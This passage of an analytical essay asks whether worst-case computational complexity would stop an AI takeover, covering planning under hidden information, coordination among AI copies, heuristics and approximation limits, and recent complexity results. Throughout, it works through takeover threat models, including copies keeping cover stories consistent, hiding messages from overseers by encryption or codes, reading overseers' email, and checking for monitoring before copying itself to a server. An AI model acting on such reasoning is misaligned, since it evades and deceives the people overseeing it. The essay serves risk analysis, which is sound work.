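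Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if the planner knows everything about the starting situation, every action has a predictable effect, and no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

One difficulty is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes only a few lines to describe, but with 64 disks it requires about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves, more than any takeover could use. If we limit plans to 1,000 steps, a computer can check a proposed plan by following it from start to finish, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-hard in general when the limit on steps grows with the problem.

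### When information is hidden

An AI planning a takeover can't see whether its overseers suspect it or whether a human helper is an informant. Its plan therefore has to specify what to do after every series of observations it might make. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts the possibilities for an agent with just two actions and two possible observations at each step. Ten steps produce about a million histories of actions and observations, and there are about $10^{105{,}217}$ plans that assign an action to every history along the way.

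The agent can use belief updating to replace its history with a probability for each situation it might be in. This record is shorter, but different histories can lead to different probabilities, so the agent may still have just as many cases to plan for. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with hidden information over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the planner has a full list of situations. The 1,000 situations that a laptop could handle in a second may therefore become unmanageable when the agent can't tell which one it is in.

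Planning is easier for an agent that observes nothing. The problem is then only NP-complete, because the plan is again a simple list of actions. But ignoring evidence is a poor way to save computation, because the best plan that doesn't use observations is usually much worse.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether a planning problem with no time limit has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. This has little practical importance, even for an agent planning for permanent control. Suppose the agent gives each step 1% less weight than the one before. Everything after the first 1,000 steps then has less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the agent can stop planning there and lose almost nothing. Garrido-Merchán notes that the corresponding undecidability result for approximate plans applies to agents that don't discount the future.

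Finding an approximately optimal plan, which would be enough for most purposes, is also hard in the worst case. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan worth any fixed fraction of the best one unless P = PSPACE. The reason is easiest to see when plans can lose reward as well as gain it. Suppose an algorithm always found a plan worth at least 1% of the best one. Whenever some plan had a positive value, the algorithm's plan would too, so its output would show whether any such plan existed, which is already PSPACE-hard to determine.

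This limit assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, which follows from P ≠ NP, so it is at least as secure as limits that assume P ≠ NP. Lusena and colleagues conclude that planners can have speed or a guarantee of quality, "but rarely both". They add that fast methods may still come close to the best plan in many cases.

Planning is easier when observations reveal a lot about the hidden situation, because the agent can rely on recent observations and forget older ones. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal plans for such problems. Quasipolynomial running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The algorithm is a large improvement in theory but could still be too slow in practice. It helps an AI only if its overseers' behaviour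 reveals what they think, so overseers who hide their suspicions make both planning and belief updating harder for the AI.

These models treat people as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for how they will react. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, but not if they are learning too. If overseers change their tests after every incident, the AI has to model how they learn, which adds more hidden facts to the planning problem.

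### Copies that can't talk freely

Takeover stories often involve many copies of one AI. If ten copies each choose among five actions, they have about 9.8 million joint actions at every step, and 20 copies have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. The copies also see different things, which is an even bigger problem for planning.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete when the plan has fewer steps than there are situations, even for two agents that share a goal. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but the solution may be exponentially long. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of this planning problem, and this limit doesn't depend on an unproven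 assumption. It holds even if the agents can agree on a plan beforehand and their combined observations would reveal the whole situation.

The proof starts from a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents are each given the address of one square and must name the tile on it, without knowing which square the other has. They lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or if they name tiles for neighbouring squares that may not lie next to each other. To be sure of avoiding this, they must agree beforehand on a tile for every square. With 40-bit addresses, the board has about a trillion squares.

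Copies of an AI would face a similar problem if overseers questioned them separately about a secret plan, because their cover story would have to stay consistent whatever the overseers asked. But a real conspiracy might be much easier than the worst case. If the copies tell the truth about everything except a few facts, most of their answers will agree automatically. Copies of one model can also predict one another's answers by considering what they would say themselves, although a copy doesn't know what another copy has seen.

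*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) shows that some limits on coordination remain even when the agents accept approximate solutions.

Planning for a team is much easier when its agents can communicate freely. Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), assume that agents can send instant, accurate messages without penalty. They prove that the team can then do no better than to have every agent report everything it observes. All the agents then have the same information, so we can replace them with a single agent that sees all the observations and chooses everyone's actions. The problem drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent with hidden information. If the combined observations reveal the whole situation, it drops to P-complete. The single agent still has to choose among all the joint actions, so planning for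 a large team can still take a lot of computation.

AI systems have already coordinated on a large scale when they could communicate openly. Sunehag describes how roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth force added, can develop a singularity in finite time. Sunehag also points out that a group may need to do more total work than a single system with the same combined resources, because coordination adds work. One agent that keeps track of everything and directs the others can avoid some of this extra work, but in a conspiracy, overseers who found that agent could learn the whole plan.

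Agents that need secrecy take a risk whenever they communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, include the risk of revealing information to competitors among the possible penalties for sending a message. When messages carry such a penalty, the agents have to plan when to communicate as well as how to act, and in the worst case this is as hard as planning without any communication.

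Occasional messages between agents may not make planning much easier. Bernstein and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for agents that share information every $K$ steps, in which the number of states to consider grows doubly exponentially with $K$. For example, $2^{2^K}$ is 16 when $K$ is 2 and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ when $K$ is 6.

Conspirators can also divide the work into parts that depend little on one another, as underground movements do with separate cells. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem becomes NP-complete if each agent fully observes its own part of the world and no agent's actions affect another's part. It can even become P-complete if the agents also have a single fixed goal. In their example, two Mars rovers that have to meet at their lander can each plan their own route. But agents that work this separately can't help one another when something goes wrong.

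The table matches each kind of planning problem to a feature of takeover scenarios.

| Planning problem | Worst-case complexity | Where it arises in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Listed situations, full information | P-complete | Small technical tasks, such as scheduling jobs on known servers |
| Situations described by many facts | PSPACE-complete | Combining money, accounts, hardware and helpers |
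| Hidden information, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Guessing what overseers intend |
| Hidden information, no time limit or discounting | Undecidable | Keeping control forever |
| Several agents, free communication | PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if they jointly see everything | Copies whose messages nobody reads |
| Several agents, costly or no communication | NEXP-complete | Copies that overseers might overhear |

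Bostrom's single AI avoids the coordination problem, but it still has to plan around what its overseers might know. Karnofsky's millions of copies could coordinate by email as long as nobody else read it. If their developer monitored every message, they would have to risk exposure or plan without communicating, which is much harder. Encryption or a hidden code could restore some communication, but they would first have to agree on it without anyone noticing.

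### What makes a shortlist good?

If the system in the ten-decision example considers only two of the 20 options each time, it has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 sequences to check instead of about $10^{13}$, a reduction by a factor of ten billion. This helps only if the two options it considers include the right one each time.

Suppose exactly one sequence succeeds, and the system picks its shortlists at random. Each shortlist has a one-in-ten chance of containing the right option, so the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Random shortlists therefore reduce the chance of finding the successful sequence by the same factor as they reduce the number of sequences to check. If each shortlist instead has a 90% chance of containing the right option, the successful sequence is kept about 35% of the time, and at 99% it is kept about 90% of the time. The system could also put four options on each shortlist,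 which gives it about a million sequences to check. If this raised the chance for each shortlist from 90% to 97%, the successful sequence would be kept about 74% of the time.

But many plans might work. If one sequence in 100 succeeds, 1,024 random sequences will include about ten that succeed. The quality of the shortlists therefore matters most when success is rare, as it would be for a weapon that had to work without testing.

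No known method guarantees a good shortlist for every problem. A shortlist of one option that was always right would be a perfect plan. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, in problems with hidden information, an agent most likely can't always choose optimal actions efficiently as it acts, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training an AI is one form of computation in advance, so this limit applies to it too.

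A planner can be sure of its choice on a particular problem if it can prove that the options it left out are worse. Otherwise it has to rely on experience with similar decisions. An AI could gain that experience by practising hacking or persuasion but, like Cotra's Alex, it couldn't rehearse the takeover itself.

### Ways around the cost

Bylander argues that explaining intelligence requires tractable theories, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". As with belief updating, people must be solving easier problems than the general ones, or solving hard ones imperfectly, and an AI could do the same. Bylander notes that his hardness results apply to every type of planner, so even planners that work in stages or react as they go have to exploit features of the particular problem or accept imperfect solutions.

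Hierarchical planning starts with broad stages, such as earning money and renting servers, and fills in the details later. If the ten decisions form two separate stages of five, the system has only 2 × $20^5$ = 6.4 million sequences to check. But it needs a reliable way to check in advance that the broad plan it chooses can be carried out in detail. Otherwise, it may spend months earning money and then find that it can't rent the servers without revealing that it's an AI. It may also miss plans in which a slightly worse first stage makes the second much easier.

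Replanning after each observation saves work because the agent never has to decide how to respond to events that don't happen. With ten possible observations after each action, a complete ten-step plan contains about 1.1 billion decisions, one for each sequence of observations the agent might have seen so far. The agent will face only ten of these decisions, and it can make each one when it arises. But it still has to choose well each time, and the best first action may depend on everything that could follow.

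A common shortcut is to assume that the most likely situation is the true one, act on that assumption, and replan after the next observation. This can lead to bad decisions when information is valuable. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody is monitoring a server. Copying itself there is worth 100 if nobody is watching and −200 if someone is. Acting on the most likely case has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Suppose the AI could instead find out for certain first, which subtracts 5 from the value of either outcome, and copy itself only if it was safe. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55. An agent that treats its best guess as certain would skip the check because it expects to learn nothing from it. If the guess is wrong and its developers shut it down, it can't replan.

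Accepting a good-enough plan can save an enormous amount of computation. Bylander discusses the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block, whereas finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But in a secret operation, extra moves can raise the risk of discovery. If each move carries a 1% risk, a 20-move plan stays secret about 82% of the time and a 40-move plan about 67%.

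A planner can also consider only plans with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small plan under hidden information belongs to a class between NP and PSPACE. The problem is probably easier than finding the best plan of any size but still hard in the worst case, and the best small plan may be much worse than the best large one.

Finally, an agent can change its environment so that it has less to predict. In Bylander's model, finding a plan takes only polynomial time if actions have no preconditions. An AI that already has money, hardware and access rights comes closer to meeting that condition, because it can take many actions without preparing for them. It could also install cameras or read its overseers' email to observe facts that would otherwise be hidden. Pynadath and Tambe note that adding sensors can simplify planning for a team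 that communicates freely.

Power can therefore partly replace computation. But a secretive AI has to get this power before it can benefit from it, and people may notice the purchases and break-ins. An AI that people willingly put in charge of their businesses and infrastructure, as in MIRI's story about handing over the keys, would get the same advantages without planning for them in secret.

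## Whether worst-case hardness limits real systems

Belief updating and planning are both intractable in the worst case, but people learn and plan anyway by solving easier problems or accepting imperfect answers. Anyone who uses complexity theory to argue against takeover scenarios has to show that an AI couldn't use these methods much better than people do.

### The argument at its strongest

Naam's version of the argument includes a simple model of an AI that designs its successor, in which the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work, so it can design a mind $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% of its own level. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. The model therefore can't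 be right as it stands, but it still illustrates how extra effort can produce smaller and smaller gains.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that even exponential growth in computing power cannot overcome computational complexity. If computing power doubles every two years, a program that needs $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables can handle one more variable every two years. A program that tries every possible order of $n$ tasks needs $n!$ steps, so going from 20 tasks to 21 takes 21 times the computing power, or almost nine years of doubling.

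If a problem with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps to solve, an AI with a million times its opponents' computing power can handle only about 20 more variables than they can in the same time.

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI researchers often use heuristics, which usually work well but come with no guarantee. But he adds that there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics", so even a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problems well. Even so, in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

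A critic can also argue that finding good heuristics is itself intractable, so no amount of training would produce them. If this and Walsh's two claims were all true, an AI couldn't overcome computational hardness through faster hardware, approximation or learning.

### Gwern's objections

Gwern objects to every link in the chain of reasoning described earlier.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact answers to every instance, while an agent can specialize, use randomness, approximate or change the task |
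| 2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes | Programs already solve some instances with millions of variables |
| 3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals | Complexity classes ignore differences in hardware and programming, and an agent can also get more computers |
| 4. A slightly larger solution earns only a slightly larger reward | In a competition, a tiny advantage can decide who wins everything |
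| 5. Slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run | Advantages accumulate |

He also rejects the idea that many AIs would have little effect together if each had little effect alone, because software is easy to copy.

The objection about hardware is weak when a problem with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps, since a million times the computing power allows only about 20 more variables. It is much stronger when the number of steps grows more slowly. If each extra variable adds only 1% to the number of steps, the same increase in power allows about 1,390 more variables, even though the growth is still exponential.

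The objection that advantages accumulate is easier to accept. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years. Gwern also points out that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet.

Gwern states an argument that AI will have only small effects, and claims that any one of his objections would destroy it if true. That is reasonable for this argument, but a particular takeover scenario is easier to refute, because it fails if no available method can manage one of its essential steps. So success on one hard problem helps defend a scenario only if the scenario's steps resemble that problem.

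### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

The tour of 1.9 million places mentioned earlier is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is far better than any known guarantee for such problems in general. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method that never gives a tour more than 50% longer than the best, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that researchers lowered this guaranteed ratio from 1.5 to $1.5 - 10^{-36}$ in 2020. The world tour's excess length is about a thousandth of what the guarantee allows. Nobody could have promised such a good result in advance, but programs could confirm it afterwards by calculating a length that no tour could beat.

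Satisfiability solvers, which search for variable values that make a logical formula true, have been just as successful. Many use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination.

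Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not $a$, or not $c$, or $d$" and "not $a$, or not $c$, or not $d$". A solver makes $a$ true, guesses values for 50 unrelated variables, and then makes $c$ true. The two clauses now require $d$ to be both true and false. A solver that only undid its latest guess could reach the same contradiction for each of the $2^{50}$ settings of the unrelated variables, or about $10^{15}$ times. A clause-learning solver adds the clause "not $a$, or not $c$", so it never again makes both $a$ and $c$ true.

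Engineers can also translate planning problems into formulas for such solvers. Gwern quotes results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose planner handled a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions. The formula had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses, so the number of possible ways to set the variables has about six million digits. The planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time, and never had to undo a guess. Rintanen describes this as an extreme case and says typical formulas have fewer than two million variables.

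Rintanen's result concerns the kind of planning that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete in general, although limiting the number of steps makes it easier. The result is therefore good evidence that worst-case hardness need not stop an AI from scheduling machines or coordinating purchases. It is weaker evidence about deceiving people, because the planner had complete information about the situation and every action had a predictable effect.

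Solvers succeed on industrial problems because these problems tend to have structure that makes them easier (Vanhove, 2024, *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning*). But the solver has to be able to use that structure. Anyone can see that 21 pigeons won't fit into 20 holes if each needs its own hole, and the problem written as a formula has only 420 variables. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the type of reasoning behind basic clause-learning solvers, the number of steps needed to reach this conclusion grows exponentially with the number of holes.

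Cryptographers design problems to have no structure that anyone knows how to exploit. Basu and Sabin reported in late November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, though Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography. Attackers can often avoid the mathematics. Gwern points to documents leaked by Edward Snowden that describe the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the mail, planting bugs in them and stealing private keys. An AI that wanted its overseers' passwords could try similar tricks, so a hard problem protects people only if the AI has no way around it.

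### Proteins and proofs

Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a problem that can be exponentially hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model, where the chain consists of two kinds of beads on a three-dimensional grid. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in an international test of protein shape prediction. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

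AlphaFold predicts the structures of natural proteins without having to solve the general folding problem. Natural proteins usually fold by themselves within seconds or minutes, and evolution tends to eliminate chains that don't fold reliably. Related proteins in different species also contain clues to their structure, because amino acids that touch each other often change together. AlphaFold learned to use such patterns, and it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

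An AI that designs new proteins has fewer of these clues, but it doesn't have to predict how every possible chain would fold. It can choose designs whose behaviour it can predict, as an engineer uses straight beams because their strength is easy to calculate. This makes protein design much easier than the NP-hardness result suggests, though the predictable designs may not include any that could become part of a self-replicating machine.

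Mathematics is a recent case. Finding a formal proof of limited length is NP-complete, so if P = NP, a computer could in principle find any reasonably short proof efficiently. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that people working on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't imagined AI would find such proofs so soon.

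But Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. That success rate is very useful to a company that can publish whatever works, but it would be far less useful to an AI whose takeover plan depended on solving one particular problem. Heuristics therefore help most in takeover scenarios that offer many alternative routes.

### Limits on approximation

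Walsh was right that heuristics have provable limits. Suppose we want to put cameras at the junctions in a building so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end. Finding the smallest number of cameras is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A simple method is to pick any corridor without a camera, put cameras at both ends, and repeat. Every solution needs a camera on at least one end of each corridor we picked, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum.

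If no more than three corridors meet at any junction, better guarantees are possible, but they are still limited. According to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), no polynomial-time method can guarantee less than 145/144 of the minimum number of cameras unless P = NP. If the minimum is 1,440 cameras, for example, that limit is 1,450, a difference few building managers would care about.

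For buildings with no such restriction, theorists suspected that the simple method's factor of two was the best possible guarantee. They could prove this only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems like colouring the towns on a map, where each road has a rule that fixes the colour of one town once we know the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, we can find it easily by trying each colour for one town and following the roads. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules conflict. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell a map where 99% of the rules can be obeyed together from one where at most 1% can.

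In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved the conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this means that doing even slightly better than a standard method is NP-hard for a range of optimization problems. In the camera problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee using at most 1.99 times the minimum number of cameras unless P = NP. Another example is Max Cut, where we divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing any more is now known to be NP-hard. OpenAI also proved the Max Cut limit directly, so it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

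This strengthens the critics' case against the claim that an AI could always approximate. But these results still limit only what can be guaranteed, and a program may find an almost perfect camera plan for every building that people actually construct. Guarantees matter most when an opponent chooses the problem. Overseers can do this to some extent with encryption or tests that are hard to predict. The laws of chemistry don't change in response to an AI's methods, so an AI can keep using a heuristic that works there.

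### Could training find good heuristics?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a suitable behaviour. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses suitable behaviours noticeably more often than random guessing would.

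The proof by van Rooij and her colleagues uses another NP-hard problem. We receive examples from an unknown source and know that either a short program gets every example right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. We have to decide which. If an engineer had an efficient learning method, we could run it on some of the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would tell us that a perfect short program exists. An efficient learning method would therefore give us an efficient randomized method for every problem in NP, which most theorists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" of human thought.

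In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The second problem is hard because the source of the examples can be almost anything, including one that somebody built to hide the answer to a difficult puzzle. Human behaviour is a much more specific source, and the proof gives no reason to think it is one of the hard ones. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider each learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

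Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim as stated. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody can train a program to recognize cats in photographs, though engineers have done so for years. Van Rooij could still ask what restriction makes the learning problem tractable, as she and her co-authors did about the brain in their 2011 letter. That is a good scientific question, but engineers can train a useful system without answering it. A takeover also doesn't require human-like behaviour, just as a chess engine can beat people without playing as they do.

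### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

The complexity results of late 2026 changed some of the theory behind the critics' argument. As Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis says that for some constant $c > 0$, which could be tiny, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. Earlier algorithms had reduced the base of the exponential, but the exponent remained proportional to $n$.

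OpenAI's algorithm takes

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. As $n$ grows, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ eventually falls below any fixed $c$, so the hypothesis is false. The algorithm even counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether there are any. Anthropic's model found its own version on 16 October, using 14 million tokens, or pieces of text, of output. Cook describes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which starts with a technique called sparsification. It replaces the formula with a list of formulas that have relatively few clauses, so that the original has a solution if at least one of the new formulas does.

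The fraction falls extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and assume the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, the exponent for 65,536 variables is still 65,536. It doesn't fall to half of $n$ until $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$.

This is why Szeider's threshold for doing better than exhaustive search is so high. The figure of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which has 39,457 digits, is for the version of the algorithm that achieves the bound above. The threshold for the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

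Even in theory, the improvement doesn't extend to every NP-hard problem. It gives faster algorithms for vertex cover, but Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural translation uses about $n \log n$ variables, which brings the exponent back above $n$.

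Theorists can also keep most of the limits they had derived from the hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under it, 3-SAT can't be solved in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or in $2^{n^a}$ steps for any other fixed $a$ below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this. For the shortest tour of $n$ points on a plane, the old hypothesis gave a limit of $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$, while the new one still rules out $2^{n^{0.49}}$. With 10,000 points, and ignoring constants, that lowers the limit from $2^{100}$ steps to about $2^{91}$, and no computer could perform either number of steps in a reasonable time.

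The Satisfiability Hypothesis could fail too. Bill Gasarch explained why he believed another hardness conjecture in a note he wrote about two years before publishing it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The conjecture concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero. Known algorithms took about $n^2$ steps, and many people had failed to lower the exponent. Then Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps even if we ignore constants. But it showed that decades of human failure were weaker evidence of impossibility than many experts had thought. Now that AI systems find new algorithms, the best method known today is a poor guide to the best method a future AI could use.

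### What asymptotic results can and can't show

AI systems have also proved new limits on computation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concern a quantity called the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the new proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent, at least in the algebraic model of computation they use.

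Unlike NP-hardness, this limit doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. But the limit Aaronson reports for Anthropic's proof is modest. If we set its unknown constant to 1, a table with 1,000 rows and columns, and so a million entries, needs at least about three million operations. The best known methods need roughly $2^{1000}$. The result also concerns exact calculation, and in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that approximates the permanent of any table without negative numbers as closely as we like.

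Linear programming shows that a method can be slow in the worst case but fast in practice. The task is to find the best values for many quantities under simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it can visit exponentially many corners on some problems, but businesses kept using it because it was fast on theirs.

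On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm for linear programming that takes a polynomial number of arithmetic steps, however many digits the numbers have. The other is a proof that the shortest route between two corners of the region of allowed solutions can be longer than any polynomial allows. From a bad starting corner, the simplex method must therefore sometimes be slow, whatever rule it uses to choose its next move. Neither result changes how fast the simplex method runs on the problems that businesses already solve with it.

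Neither critics nor defenders of takeover scenarios can infer from a hardness theorem or a faster algorithm whether an AI would succeed at a particular step. They need to know how large the problem is, what structure it has, and how good an answer the plan requires. Researchers can often measure how well existing programs do on problems similar to the technical steps, but they have much less to measure for steps like deceiving a watchful overseer or taking over a government.

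P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Aaronson had written a week earlier that he felt a proof was "not far". A proof either way might change little in practice. Fortnow explains that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

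A fast, practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would help whoever had it first, because it would break most encryption and make short plans easy to find when the planner knows the whole situation. Planning around what overseers might secretly know could still be hard, because that problem is PSPACE-complete and nobody has shown that P = NP would make such problems easy.

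## What more search and longer reasoning cost in practice

Researchers can measure how much compute a better answer takes on a problem of realistic size by giving a trained model more inference compute and recording how much better it does. We can't work this out from a theorem about growth.

A model can use the extra compute to reason for longer, writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. This gives it a chance to catch mistakes, but producing twice as much text takes at least twice as much compute. It can also answer the same question many times and let a test, a vote or another model pick the best answer. In tree search, a program generates several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and continues from the best.

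Using many agents mainly saves time. If a job takes one agent 100 hours and can be split into 100 equal parts, 100 agents can finish it in an hour for about the same price, plus the cost of communication between them.

### Equal gains at multiplied cost

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves and searched ahead during each game. He found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until almost no search was left to cut.

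Jones also found that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. In that contest, a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 91% of the time, and one with a thousand times as much wins 99.9%. But the compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, so ten such increases would multiply it by about 280 million. Beating an opponent at Hex therefore took far less compute than playing perfectly, and better-than-human reasoning differs from ideal reasoning in the same way.

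Language models show a similar pattern. A 2024 OpenAI chart shows how well o1, its first reasoning model, did on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The scores rise in a nearly straight line, but each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord has written several essays on how easily such charts obscure how much compute the gains require. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he calculates that going from about 20% to 80% correct took 100 times as much inference compute, and says this is typical. The same improvement from more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, would have taken about 10,000 times as much training compute.

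The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported an even steeper rise in compute in December 2024. A preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles at one setting and 87.5% at another that used 172 times as much compute, so the extra compute cut its errors roughly in half.

These figures give a rough idea of how much compute near-ideal reasoning might need. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, errors fell from 80% to 20%, and each of those two halvings took about ten times the compute. As shown earlier, a 100-step plan with no room for error needs about 99.9% reliability at each step. Cutting errors from 20% to 0.1% takes between seven and eight more halvings. If each also took ten times the compute, reaching 0.1% would take about 44 million times the compute used at 20%. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue that far, and on the ARC puzzles each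 halving took much more compute.

Agents today waste some of the compute they use. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes a capable agent that spends several minutes re-reading a website's files before it changes two lines. Yin and Feng tested a method in which the agent estimates how much work a task needs, tries the smallest plan that might succeed, and looks at more files only if a check fails. On 121 simulated editing tasks, this method succeeded every time and cost 85% less than the most thorough approach, which also succeeded every time. The savings were smaller in a test with a real model, and the method depends on having a check that reliably reveals failure.

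### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

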